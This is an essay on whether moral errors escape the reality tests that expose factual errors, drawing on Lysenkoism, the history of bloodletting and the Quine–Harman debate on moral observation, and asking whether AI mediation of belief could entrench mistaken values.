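# Does reality test values as it tests facts? Moral error and entrenchment when AI mediates belief

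## What does it mean for reality to test a belief?

A society can hold mistaken beliefs about how the world works and about how people ought to live. Researchers who think about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence worry that such errors could become very hard to undo once AI systems answer most people's questions, teach their children and draft much of what they write. Moral errors may be more likely than factual ones to become entrenched in this way, because factual errors often have bad consequences that people notice, while a society may not notice that its values are wrong.

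In one imaginary society, everybody believes that salt is a fertiliser. Farmers spread it on the barley, the barley dies, and after a few hungry winters somebody starts to wonder about the salt. In another, everybody with any power believes that it is permissible to enslave the people who live in the hills. The powerful act on this belief too, and they eat well while the hill people bring in the harvest and build the roads. The hill people suffer, run away and sometimes revolt, and any of them could explain what is wrong with the arrangement. But the owners believe only that slavery is permissible, not that it is pleasant for slaves, so it is hard to name an event that should make them doubt their belief as the dead barley made the farmers doubt theirs.

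### Five links, any of which can break

A reality test reveals the salt farmers' error. In such a test, acting on a belief produces results that can show the belief to be wrong, whatever people think of it. A completed test has five links.

1. People act on the belief.
2. The result differs from what they expected.
3. Somebody notices the difference.
4. The belief gets the blame, rather than the weather or the neighbours.
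5. Those able to revise the belief hear of this, and revise it.

If any link breaks, the error is safe. This happens more often than one might think, even with quite ordinary factual beliefs.

People cannot test their beliefs about actions they never try. *Is Behavioural Economics Doomed?*, a book on economic theory, calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which everyone is right about what they see and possibly wrong about everything else. *Superstition and Rational Learning* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) asks which such errors should last even among patient, rational people. Its example is the Code of Hammurabi, which settled some accusations by whether a person survived in the river. A false belief about the result of a single unusual act is fragile, because a patient person may find the act worth trying once. The belief about the river can be tested only after two or more departures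 from normal conduct, so hardly anyone has a reason to gather the evidence. Similarly, a country that has never freed its slaves has not tested its beliefs about what would happen if it did.

Sometimes people do act, but the result doesn't surprise them. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, a review of how organisations learn from experience, describe "superstitious learning", in which people feel that they are learning but are wrong about how their actions affect outcomes. In very good times nearly every routine meets its target, so a useless one looks like a success. They add that different groups in an organisation often have different targets and so judge the same outcome differently. This matters especially for the slaveholders, because their values determine which results they count as good. If they give no weight to the misery of the hill people, the results look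 fine to them, because they are judging slavery by a standard that already assumes it is acceptable.

People can also fail to learn from evidence because they don't notice it. In *Learning Through Noticing*, Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein (2014) studied Indonesian farmers who grow seaweed by tying pieces of it, called pods, to lines in the sea. Almost all the farmers had a view on how far apart to tie the pods, but about 85% did not know how big their pods were and would not guess at the best size. Trials on the farmers' own plots suggested that their spacing was close to optimal but their pod size was far from it. Taking part in the trials did little to change the farmers' methods, which they altered only after the researchers gave them a summary of their yields by pod size. This kind of inattention sustains itself because a farmer who thinks pod size is unimportant does not track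 it, and so never sees that it matters.

People can also blame the wrong thing for a bad result. *Restoring Trust* (Michelson, Magomba and Maertens, 2024) reports that 77% of the farmers surveyed in one region of Tanzania had concerns about the quality of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, although earlier laboratory tests on urea from all the region's dealers had found less than 1% of samples short of nitrogen. *Misattribution prevents learning* (Hoel, Michelson and colleagues, 2024) offers a model of why years of use had not removed these concerns. Good fertiliser in a bad year can give the same harvest as bad fertiliser in a good year, so a farmer who already suspects the dealer can mistake bad luck for bad quality, season after season. In a randomised trial, telling farmers the laboratory results, in partnership with a university they trusted, cut their average level of concern by 30%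 and raised the share using urea by 10 percentage points. The probability of having any concern fell by only 12%, so most of them presumably kept some doubts.

People who have a stake in a belief are especially good at shifting blame away from it. Levitt and March note that advocates of a failed policy tend to conclude that nobody pursued it vigorously enough. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that enslaved people who ran away had a mental disease, which he named drapetomania. He believed slavery was so good for slaves that only the sick would flee it, so he blamed the escapes on the runaways rather than on slavery.

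Finally, the news may never reach anyone who can act on it. *Democracy as a Universal Value* (Sen, 1999) reports that nearly 30 million people died in the Chinese famine of 1958–61, while the policies behind it stayed in place for three years. Sen attributes this to the absence of a free press, opposition parties and competitive elections. Information was also distorted inside the government. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) documents how local officials competed to exaggerate their grain yields to suit Mao's hopes for the Great Leap Forward. The people who were starving could tell that the policies were failing, but they had no way to make the government respond.

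All of these failures except Cartwright's concern plain matters of fact, so a factual error can evidently survive a lot of contrary experience. But in each of them someone could repair the broken link. A laboratory can measure nitrogen, and a free press can print a death toll. It is less clear what there is to repair in the invented case of the owners. If their belief predicts nothing, no result can contradict it, and better measurement will not help. Whether moral beliefs are like that is disputed.

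### Facts, values and what it takes to entrench them

A factual belief is a belief about how things are, were or will be, such as the belief that salt feeds barley. An evaluative belief, or value, is a belief about what is good, bad, right, wrong or worth wanting. The belief that slavery is permissible is an evaluative belief, and also a moral one because it concerns right and wrong. Much of what people say in moral argument combines factual and evaluative beliefs. Suppose the owners hold that slavery is permissible because the hill people could not feed themselves if they were free. This is a mixed belief, meaning an evaluative belief that people hold partly because of factual claims that can be checked. A free and well-fed village in the next valley would contradict the factual part. The owners might then give up the evaluative part too, or they might find another reason for it, in which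 case their belief never depended much on the factual claim.

Entrenchment is the state of a shared belief that has become hard to change, for whatever reason. The term is not a criticism, since it applies even to the belief that smallpox is contagious, which is about as entrenched as a belief can be. Lock-in is entrenchment so strong that change is very unlikely for a very long time, though writers on AI define it in several ways. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) applies the word when key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of what human-level AI would make feasible, argues that this definition depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is a problem if those actors were built not to want to change. It instead defines global value lock-in by probability. Many values might have ended up guiding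 the powerful before lock-in, but afterwards only a much smaller set has any real chance of doing so, for millions of years or more. The paper notes that this definition covers both a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, which is a drawback.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use "lock-in" to mean that a set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade. They are concerned with AI mediation, in which people form, check and express beliefs through AI systems that answer, summarise, advise, teach or draft. Language models learn what people believe from what people write, and people pick up beliefs from the models. Developers then train the next models on what those people write. Qiu and colleagues formally model how this feedback loop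 could fix a false belief in place. They illustrate the danger with geocentrism, for domains where there is an objective truth, and with slavery and racism, for domains where there is none. Placing slavery and racism in the second group takes a side on whether moral questions have objective answers, which philosophers have not settled.

### What a moral consensus could be wrong about

A mistaken moral consensus is a widely shared moral belief that is false or, on views without moral truths, would not survive full information and careful reflection. This definition covers two worries. One is that people will get stuck with a moral belief they would drop if they knew more or thought harder. The other is that they will learn and reflect as well as anyone could, settle on a view, and still be wrong, which philosophers call fundamental error.

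A moral realist can have both worries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. A consensus about slavery can then be wrong in the same sense as a consensus about salt, and nothing guarantees that reflection will find the error. Realism also offers some comfort. *AGI and Lock-in* says that, if some form of realism holds, institutions that take philosophy seriously might converge on similar conduct from very different starting points. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue certain inquiries could lock in whatever values they started with. This comfort depends on inquiry tending to find moral truth, which realism alone does not imply.

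Other philosophers tie moral truth to idealised reflection, so that an act is wrong if people would condemn it once they were fully informed and had thought it through. Such views make morality depend on minds in some sense, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* warns that "mind-dependence" is a slippery notion (minds design cars, but cars go on existing when nobody thinks about them). The worry about getting stuck is most pressing on these views, because reflection determines what is morally true, and a society that hands its reflection over to AI systems may lose its only way of finding out. Fundamental error is mostly ruled out, since any belief that ideal reflection would endorse is true. But reflection may have more than one end. Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, imagines a great hall of ideal observers, each better informed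 or more sensitive than the last, in which a person might admire two observers who lead in different directions. If so, a consensus could be mistaken according to one line of reflection and correct according to another.

The hardest case is expressivism, which holds that a moral judgment expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Attitudes do not seem like things that can be mistaken. *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken* (Ridge, 2015) quotes Simon Blackburn's answer at length. Blackburn starts from the traits he admires in a judge, including information, imagination and coherence. On his account, to fear that one's opinion is wrong is to fear that it comes from a lack of these traits and that one would give it up if they improved. This is enough to make sense of the owners' error, and of the worry that AI could keep people from outgrowing a similar one.

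Blackburn's account may not be enough for fundamental error. Egan argued in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that it fails here. Call a moral belief stable if no change that the believer would regard as an improvement would lead them to give it up. An expressivist can say that somebody else's belief is stable and wrong. The stock example is a perfectly coherent Caligula who thinks torture is the thing to do. But if "I might be wrong" means "some improvement might change my mind", nobody can say that their own belief is both stable and possibly wrong. Each person would be immune to a kind of error that everyone else can make. Blackburn replied that what a person would regard as an improvement can differ from what really is one. Ridge thinks this reply is sound but incomplete, and gives an expressivist account of "might" that lets people coherently think their own stable beliefs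 might be wrong. Bex-Priestley accepts the immunity and argues that it does no harm, since it rules out only an unhealthy sort of moral scepticism.

This dispute matters less for lock-in than it seems. If we worry about the values of people three centuries from now, we are worrying about someone else's error, and all sides agree that expressivists can account for that. Expressivists have difficulty only with the worry that our own values are bad even after all the reflection we could ask for.

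### The argument in steps

The bluntest statement of the contrast between facts and values comes from AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a list of AI dangers on the website of MIRI, a research institute concerned with those dangers, observes that "reality hits back" when a system in training has a wrong belief. Its predictions fail, and the training process corrects whatever produced them. Nothing comparable happens to a choice of goals, where many different options are each coherent on reflection. Yudkowsky is writing about machines, and it takes some argument to carry the point over to societies. One way to set it out is this:

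1. False factual beliefs tend to meet reality tests.
2. False moral beliefs often do not.
3. When a false belief meets no reality test, people correct it only by other means, such as argument, protest or contact with people who live differently.
4. AI mediation may weaken those other means.
5. So values are especially easy to entrench once AI mediates belief.

Those who think there are no moral truths can read "false" as "unable to survive full information and careful reflection". The conclusion is only tentative, because the premise about AI is qualified by "may". It also compares moral errors with factual ones, and the premises do not guarantee that comparison. If farmers stop looking at their fields and ask an assistant about fertiliser instead, AI mediation weakens reality tests as well, and factual errors might become just as easy to entrench as moral ones, even if all four premises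 are true.

Different kinds of evidence bear on the steps. The claim that factual errors meet tests can be checked against history, by looking at how long an error lasted and what ended it when a state acted on it on a large scale, as the Soviet Union did with Trofim Lysenko's theories of heredity. The claim about moral errors is partly philosophical, since W. V. Quine and Gilbert Harman both doubted that observation can check ethics as it checks science. It also depends on whether bad consequences have in fact overturned bad values. The history of moral reform bears on that question and on the other means of correction. Models and experiments on why people go along with a view they privately doubt also bear on those other means.

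Evidence on AI mediation comes from how developers train their systems, experiments that give some people an AI assistant and measure any change in their opinions, and records of ordinary use. Qiu and colleagues, for instance, used logs of real conversations to check whether the diversity of what users wrote changed after each new model came out. To support the word "especially", though, a study would have to measure both factual and evaluative beliefs in the same people using the same system.

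## Did failed harvests expose Lysenkoism?

The usual real-life counterpart of the salt farmers is the Soviet Union under Trofim Lysenko. Lysenko's theory of heredity was false, and many of his methods failed. In the popular story, Soviet leaders adopted the theory because it suited their politics, and crop failures forced them to give it up. Much of this is true, but the state took more than thirty years to drop him, and for a good part of that time bad harvests helped him.

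### What Lysenko claimed

Lysenko was a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family who became famous in the late 1920s for a technique called vernalisation. Farmers sow winter wheat in the autumn because it needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but the seedlings die if the winter is too harsh. Lysenko moistened and chilled the seed so that farmers could sow it in spring instead. The technique does make spring sowing possible, though he was not the first to discover this. He also said that it would greatly raise yields, but none of the earlier American, Russian and German studies cited in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019), a history of the affair, had found that it raised them.

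*The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (deJong-Lambert and Krementsov, 2017) describes how Lysenko expanded his claims about treating seeds into a general theory of biology. He came to hold that vernalisation altered a plant's heredity as well as its growth, so that a winter variety could permanently become a spring variety. He also held that grafting plants together mixed their heredity and that their offspring would inherit the mixture. With help from the philosopher Isaak Prezent, he developed these ideas into "Michurinist biology", named after a popular fruit breeder. The doctrine denied that genes exist and held that an organism's surroundings shape its heredity and that it passes on the traits it acquires.

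These claims differ in how easily a farmer could test them. A farmer with two strips of land can sow treated seed on one and untreated seed on the other, and after a few seasons will have a fair idea whether the treatment is worth the trouble. But no farmer can find out by farming whether genes exist. Lysenko's reputation for practical results made his theory more credible, so it mattered a great deal whether anybody checked those results.

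Lysenko made his claims hard to check. *Lysenko and Lysenkoism* (Sheehan, 1978) describes very small samples, inaccurate records, almost no control groups and a habit of reporting only successes. Lysenko told colleagues that he needed "only such people as will obtain the results I need". In 1937 he announced that he had converted Kooperatorka, a winter wheat, into a spring wheat. According to *Making Sense of the Lysenko Affair* (Flores, 2021), an essay in a communist magazine, the experiment used two samples, one of which died.

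### Two famines that helped him

In 1929 several leading breeders and plant physiologists called vernalisation promising and advised thorough testing before farms adopted it. The authorities skipped the testing and in 1931 ordered farms to start at once. About 6 million people died in the famine of 1932–33. Lysenko did not cause the famine, which Borinskaya and colleagues blame on the forced collectivisation of farms, the seizure of grain, drought and crop failure. But it gave the government reason to look harder at its agricultural experts. The commissar for agriculture instead asked Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, to "provide full assistance" to Lysenko's work, and Vavilov complied in good faith.

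Geneticists promised new crop varieties in four or five years, and Lysenko promised them in two or three. The hungrier a country is, the more attractive the quicker promise becomes, and the less willing people are to spend three seasons on trials. The failed harvests therefore lowered the standard of evidence when they should have raised it.

By 1935 some people had noticed that vernalisation was failing. It took an impractical amount of labour, and it could do harm because treated seed germinated less well. The reality test failed only at assigning blame for these results. Lysenko said that enemies had sabotaged his work, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, who was already looking for enemies everywhere. During the Great Purge of 1936–38 the state shot 12 of the 52 members of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences. Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The secret police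 arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in 1943.

Terror of this kind damages a reality test by supplying a false cause for each failure and frightening off the people who could identify the true one. Pollock observes in *Lysenko Affair* that challenging Lysenko became riskier just as specialists were growing more certain that his proposals did not work. The terror did not reliably spare even Lysenko's friends. Flores, citing the historian David Joravsky, reports that none of his three mentors survived the purges.

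After the war, another famine killed about 2 million people, and Stalin again needed an explanation and a remedy. Late in 1946 he personally gave Lysenko 200 grams of seed of branching wheat, whose ears fork into several heads. Lysenko knew that earlier attempts to grow it commercially had failed, but he promised Stalin 15,000 kg per hectare, about twenty times the usual yield. Ordinary wheat was then yielding 700–800 kg, and perhaps 2,000 kg in an exceptionally good season. A single harvest could refute Lysenko's claim, but by the time it came in, he would have the power to punish anyone who brought up the promise.

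Lysenko got that power in August 1948, at a week-long session of the agricultural academy. Stalin had personally reviewed his opening speech. Of the 56 people who spoke, eight defended genetics or at least the freedom to study it. One of them pointed out that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye that geneticists had bred. Lysenko then disclosed that the party's Central Committee had approved his report, which made further criticism an offence against the party. Three of the eight recanted immediately and others later. Only Joseph Rapoport refused, and the party expelled him. That autumn universities dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or were demoted.

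Such an extreme outcome was unusual even under Stalin. The party intervened in five academic disputes in those years, and Siegelbaum notes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that the other four (in philosophy, linguistics, physiology and political economy) ended less clearly. Lysenkoism shows how badly a reality test can fail, but it is not typical of factual errors, even in the Soviet Union.

### What happened in the fields

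Official Soviet philosophy held that practice is the test of truth, so the state should have judged Lysenko by his crops. Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970), a standard history, covers this in a chapter called "The Criterion of Practice". The chapter is divided into potatoes, corn and land, each of which went wrong in a different way.

Potatoes grown in the hot south of the country degenerated, giving poorer crops each year, largely because of viruses. Lysenko blamed heat and ageing, and told farms to plant in summer so that the tubers would form in cooler weather. Joravsky's 1962 article *The Lysenko Affair* uses the dispute over these diseases as a case study. The case is a problem for the view that practice settles theory, because summer planting was not a foolish idea. According to Sheehan, even Vavilov thought well of it. A method can help for reasons unrelated to its inventor's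 explanation, and a farmer whose potatoes improve has no reason to ask about viruses.

Corn allowed a clearer comparison. American breeders were crossing inbred lines to make hybrid corn, and by the 1940s most farmers in the Corn Belt were growing it. Lysenko opposed inbreeding on principle. Nikita Khrushchev, who took over after Stalin's death in 1953, admired American corn and had hybrid seed imported from Iowa. The imports could have ended Lysenko's influence, but Khrushchev had staked much of his reputation on agriculture, and Pollock says that Lysenko won him over with promises of better corn and dairy cows. Khrushchev was therefore importing seed developed through genetics while taking advice from Lysenko, who denied that genes exist.

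Lysenko's clearest failure was with trees. Stalin wanted great belts of forest planted across the steppe. Lysenko believed that plants of one species do not compete with each other, so he had the seeds sown in clusters, expecting the seedlings to cooperate. The seedlings died in large numbers. *Getting Started on Lysenkoism* (Young 1978) cites an estimate that cluster planting wasted a billion roubles. Newspapers went on reporting successes, although Flores says that officials soon removed Lysenko from positions of responsibility for the plan.

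The harm is hard to find in wheat, the most important crop. Young summarises work by the biologists Richard Lewontin and Richard Levins, whose statistics on wheat yields show no clear damage from Lysenkoism. Lewontin and Levins were Marxists who wanted to replace the Cold War account of the affair, but dismissing their figures for that reason would be rash. National yields depend on weather, machinery, fertiliser and whether the government has just taken the farmers' grain, and these could easily hide the effect of a mistaken seed treatment. If so, even an honest official with complete harvest figures could not have detected the error from them. He would have needed field trials with control plots, which the critics had asked for in 1929.

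One other reason the damage to wheat may look small is that people stopped doing what Lysenko said. Flores, again following Joravsky, reports that in the 1940s local officials increasingly dropped vernalisation and went back to methods that worked, while continuing to praise Lysenko in public. They were responsible for the grain, and praising Lysenko did them no harm. Farming practice therefore improved in response to bad results well before anyone could correct the doctrine.

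The other is that breeders went on using genetics. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had studied under Vavilov, bred high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. At the 1948 session he said that he had based this work on Michurinist biology. Borinskaya and colleagues say that leading breeders were relying on Vavilov's legacy and only pretending to follow Lysenko. This deception allowed good wheat to be grown and preserved real knowledge. It also spoiled the evidence, since every good harvest from Luk'ianenko's wheat could be publicly credited to the theory he was quietly ignoring.

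### What finally brought him down

By 1951 the failures were plain enough that people were reporting them to Stalin. That year the country's largest agricultural conference ignored Lysenko's ideas, and the party expelled Prezent. In 1952, with Stalin's permission, a botanical journal printed an attack on Lysenko's views about species. When more attacks followed after Stalin's death, the affair looked over from abroad. Kolar's 1953 essay *After the Fall of Lyssenko* took the criticism for a coordinated campaign to disown him, but Lysenko did not fall until eleven years later.

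Letters from scientists and from farm workers, who had seen for themselves that the techniques did not work, now reached the authorities. The farm workers had presumably known this for years, but saying so had become less dangerous. In October 1955 more than 300 scientists signed a letter asking the party leadership to end Lysenko's control of biology. Borinskaya and colleagues attribute the letter to the decline in repression and censorship under Khrushchev, and it is hard to imagine anyone collecting 300 signatures in 1949. Lysenko lost the presidency of the academy soon afterwards, but he stayed on as Khrushchev's adviser, and criticising him was still unsafe.

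Foreign science helped expose Lysenkoism in a way that no Soviet harvest could. Geneticists abroad kept working beyond Stalin's reach, and after the discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953, even non-biologists could see that something was wrong with a biology without genes. But foreign help could also endanger Soviet geneticists. In 1945 they had asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against Lysenko, and those colleagues responded with translations and hostile reviews. This worked well until 1947, according to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov. Then the Cold War began, and having friends in the West became a reason for suspicion. The same evidence could help or hurt the geneticists depending on how the Soviet government regarded the country it came from.

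Lysenko finally lost the state's support in October 1964, when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev. One of the main charges against Khrushchev was that agriculture had stagnated since 1958. Young mentions in particular the disastrous results of Khrushchev's campaign to plough up the "virgin lands" of the east, which Lysenko had supported with a scientific memorandum. Bad farming had many causes, of which Lysenko was one, and it helped to end Lysenkoism indirectly, by weakening Khrushchev.

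Even then the correction was slow. The man who had chaired the 1948 session ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978. Lysenko's followers kept university departments and trained new supporters in them, and a tacit ban on criticising him lasted until the mid-1980s. In 2014 one of his former students published a book, partly funded by a Russian Ministry of Culture programme, that presents him as a great scientist who saved the country from famine.

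### Why the physicists escaped

Soviet ideologists disliked relativity and quantum mechanics about as much as they disliked genes, and planned a session to condemn both theories. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, only the military importance of nuclear research prevented it.

Part of the explanation is that physics faced a clearer test, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, while wheat yields vary with the rain. But the planners called off the session before the first Soviet bomb test in August 1949, so they acted out of fear of a result they could foresee, not in response to an actual one. Even if a test had failed, a government that could blame saboteurs for poor germination could certainly have blamed them for the bomb too.

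Perhaps it mattered more that modern physics had no available rival. Lysenko could promise Stalin better wheat without using genetics, and sooner than the geneticists could. The critics of modern physics could quote Lenin, but they had no design for a bomb that didn't rely on the physics they rejected. Stalin could therefore punish geneticists and still believe that he was improving the harvest, but he could not have believed that punishing physicists would help him build the bomb.

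The physicists later extended some of their protection to geneticists. Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and leaders of the nuclear and space programmes signed the 1955 letter, and in 1956 and 1957 physics institutes set up laboratories where geneticists could work.

### An error that needed no police

Factual errors can also survive without the suppression of evidence that protected Lysenkoism. European doctors bled patients for fevers, inflammations and many other complaints from the time of the Hippocratic writers, in the fifth century BC, until well into the nineteenth century. We now know that this did most patients no good and seriously harmed some. Doctors acted on their belief in bloodletting every day and had every reason to want their patients to live, yet the practice continued without any government having to threaten them.

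The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguishes "kind" learning environments from "wicked" ones. *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), a post on the education blog Learning Spy, explains that feedback is accurate and reliable in a kind environment and missing or biased in a wicked one. Weather forecasters work in a kind environment because they find out the next day whether it rained. One of Hogarth's wicked cases is an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before any symptoms appeared. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which gave them typhoid and made his predictions come true.

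Bloodletting also gave misleading feedback, though less dramatically. Most people with a fever recover whatever the doctor does. Losing a pint of blood also makes a feverish patient quieter and often cooler, so the patient seemed to improve within minutes. When a patient died, the doctor blamed the strength of the disease or the family's delay in sending for him. The Tanzanian farmers had the same trouble judging their fertiliser, except that the doctors erred in the treatment's favour. And since doctors bled nearly everyone who was seriously ill, they rarely saw how similar patients fared without bloodletting.

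Only counting could reveal the error. In an 1816 thesis, the Scottish army surgeon Alexander Hamilton described how he and two colleagues had divided 366 sick soldiers among themselves by turns. Hamilton and one colleague bled nobody and together lost six men. The third surgeon bled his patients and lost 35. Historians doubt that the trial took place as he described it, and almost nobody noticed the thesis, which was in Latin. Pierre Louis, a Paris physician, had more influence with a study published as a book in 1835. He compared 77 pneumonia patients, some first bled early in the illness and others late. Those bled early recovered about three days sooner on average, but 44% of them died, against 25% of those bled later. Louis had no group without bleeding, and the two groups differed in other ways, so he concluded only that bleeding did much less than people thought. In 1849 Joseph Dietl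 in Vienna reported on 380 pneumonia patients. About a fifth of those who were bled died, compared with about 7% of those who received only rest and diet.

Doctors did bleed less in the following decades, though historians disagree about how much the numbers contributed. Some defenders of bleeding accepted the new results without admitting error. William Alison, an Edinburgh professor, argued in the 1850s that the diseases themselves had changed, so that bleeding had been right for the vigorous fevers of his youth but not for the feebler ones that came later. Nobody could go back and check whether the earlier fevers had been different. As late as 1892, William Osler's textbook, the most respected of its day, suggested that doctors had lately been bleeding pneumonia patients too little.

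People can make a wicked environment kinder. In the post *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, the software engineer Brooker (2019) uses Hogarth's distinction to advise designers to build systems that are kind to the people learning to run them. A controlled trial does this for medicine by showing doctors what happens to patients who are not bled, whom they would otherwise never see. Control plots would have done it for vernalisation. Lysenko and the police together did the reverse, making Soviet farming wicked when it would otherwise have been a fairly kind place to learn about seed treatments.

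False factual beliefs therefore tend to meet reality tests, but these tests only provide evidence against the beliefs and do not correct them on their own. Bloodletting went uncorrected for over two thousand years mainly because doctors did not compare patients who were bled with patients who were not, and Lysenkoism lasted about thirty years mainly because it was dangerous to criticize. Factual errors do seem special in that evidence against them keeps appearing. Even if Stalin silenced every geneticist in the country, branching wheat would still not yield 15,000 kg per hectare, so anyone who was later free to check could find out that Lysenko had been wrong.

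## Can a moral belief be tested by observation?

The owners who think it permissible to enslave the hill people have no test of that belief comparable to weighing Lysenko's branching wheat. Some philosophers have argued that this is because observation can check scientific claims in a way that it cannot check ethical ones. Their critics reply that this contrast relies on too simple a picture of how observation checks any claim.

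### Rabbits and outrages

Quine (1978), in *On the Nature of Moral Values*, begins with a dog that takes no interest in a turnip lying behind a tree. The dog may not know the turnip is there, or it may not want a turnip. Seeing the turnip would inform the dog but wouldn't make it want one.

*Morton White's Moral Pragmatism* (Sinclair 2011) quotes Quine regretting the "methodological infirmity" of ethics compared with science. A scientist can predict an event and observe whether it happens, and the result doesn't depend on the scientist's theory. We can't check whether an act is wrong in this way, because "we can judge the morality of an act only by our moral standards themselves". The slave owners' own standard permits slavery, so inspecting their estates will not change their minds.

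Quine called a sentence an observation sentence if all speakers of a language accept or reject it alike when their senses are stimulated in the same way. Examples are "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit". A chemist's theory may imply that a strip of litmus paper will turn red in a certain liquid. Anybody in the room can see whether it does, and if it turns green, the chemist has to revise some belief. For Quine, science is objective because its theories can be checked against sentences like these, on which everyone agrees.

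He then tested a moral sentence, "That's outrageous". To give it the best chance, he imagined acts that everybody would condemn on sight, such as beating a disabled person or stealing a wreath. He argued that the sentence still fails because people also call many acts outrageous based on information that other witnesses lack. For example, a man driving off in a stolen car looks much the same as a man driving off in his own. People rarely rely on such information to identify a rabbit. Quine attributed the difference to emotion. The same stimulus reliably gives people the same sensation, but whether it also makes them indignant depends on what else they believe.

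Morton White, once Quine's colleague at Harvard, thought that Quine's own philosophy did not justify this conclusion. Quine held that beliefs face experience in groups, so a surprising result shows that something is wrong but not what. White included moral principles in the groups and moral feelings among the experiences. His example is a woman who has ended a pregnancy. She has accepted that anyone who takes the life of a human being does something wrong and that a fetus is a human being. These beliefs imply that she has done wrong, but she doesn't feel that she has. White treats this feeling like litmus paper that turns green when a chemist expected red. She may give up the moral principle, deny that a fetus is a human being, or decide that there are stronger reasons to distrust the feeling. The chemist can likewise revise his theory or his other assumptions, or decide that he misread the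 paper.

White also thought Quine was asking too much of "That's outrageous". If an observation sentence needs only most speakers to agree, Quine's best case qualifies. Scientists who say "That's green" because an instrument has detected a certain wavelength also rely on information that most people lack.

Owen Flanagan objected to the example "outrageous" because the word is very general, and people apply it less consistently than narrower words such as "cruel". He proposed a sentence to the effect that it is cruel of that man to torture his disabled victim, which he considered close to "That's a rabbit". Jay Campbell answered that this sentence has two parts, and that the part about cruelty still depends on what each speaker believes.

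Robert Sinclair thinks that Campbell's answer no longer works, because Quine eventually accepted that every observation sentence depends on background beliefs to some extent. Sinclair thinks it is more useful to ask how much of a sentence's use a child could learn just by responding to what is in front of them. The child could learn a good deal about "That's bad" this way, but not much about "That's outrageous" and perhaps not much about "That's cruel". Sinclair therefore groups "That's bad" with "It's raining". He does not include White's feelings of obligation, because they depend too much on other beliefs, but he thinks that a person's moral views should still fit with those feelings.

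This may give ethics some contact with experience, but it will not challenge the owners' acceptance of slavery. A child learns to say "That's bad" from adults who use the word when they think it applies, and Quine himself attributed the uniformity of people's moral values to careful teaching. The owners' children learn to say it when a slave strikes an overseer but not when an overseer strikes a slave. Their reports will be prompt and unanimous in favour of slavery. The hill people would report something else, but White's relaxed standard, which requires only that most speakers agree, makes it easier to leave them out.

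### The proton and the cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) allowed for far more moral observation than Quine had, but still found a gap between ethics and science.

He starts with the principle that if we can save either five people or one, we should save the five. This seems right for a doctor in an emergency room who could devote everything to the worst-injured patient or save five others instead. It seems badly wrong for a doctor who could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man who has come in for routine tests and sharing out his organs. The principle has failed a test against our feelings about imagined cases. Physicists do thought experiments too, relying on a sense of what should happen that comes from long familiarity with current theory, but they can also do real experiments.

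Harman next looks for a real experiment in ethics. Suppose you turn a corner and see some children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight. You see that this is wrong without having to work it out. Harman accepts this as an observation. It relies on moral ideas you already hold, but seeing that children are burning a cat also relies on knowing what children, cats and petrol are. He thinks moral and factual observations differ in what it takes to explain why you made them.

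He compares this with a physicist watching a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails. The physicist sees a trail and immediately thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this thought includes a proton. Physical theory explains the proton, the proton explains the trail, and the trail and the physicist's training together explain the thought. If the training alone would have produced the thought with no proton in the chamber, the thought would not be evidence for a proton.

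To explain why you thought the children were doing wrong, we need to mention the children, the petrol, the cat and your moral sensibility, which probably came from your upbringing. We don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat really was wrong. Harman says that even if the children were perverse and did it *because* it was wrong, their belief that it was wrong would explain their act.

The principle that causing unnecessary suffering is wrong may explain why burning the cat was wrong, if it was. But it does not explain why you had the thought "That's wrong", and Harman holds that scientific theories are ultimately justified by explaining why observations, like that thought, occur. Nobody perceives the number 12, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it. Ethics seems to lack this kind of support, because nobody needs it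 to explain what they observe.

An owner watches a whipping and thinks "Quite right", while a visitor beside him thinks "That's wrong". If Harman is right, upbringing explains both thoughts equally well, so neither is evidence of whether whipping is wrong.

### If the children had been stroking the cat

Nicholas Sturgeon replied in 1984 that moral facts explain many things, including our moral judgments. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) sets out the test he used. If an assumption is irrelevant to why something happened, then it would still have happened, and we could have explained it just as well, had the assumption been false. So we should ask whether you would still have judged that what the children were doing was wrong if it had not been wrong.

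Sturgeon thought that if the act had not been wrong, you usually would not have judged it wrong. Its pointless cruelty makes it wrong, so if the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would have been doing something else. Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022), a page of course notes, suggests that they might have been petting the cat, in which case you would have thought nothing of it. This reasoning assumes that moral properties *supervene* on natural ones, which means that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Sturgeon applied the test to actions as well as judgments. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have been a different sort of man and would not have ordered the extermination of the Jews.

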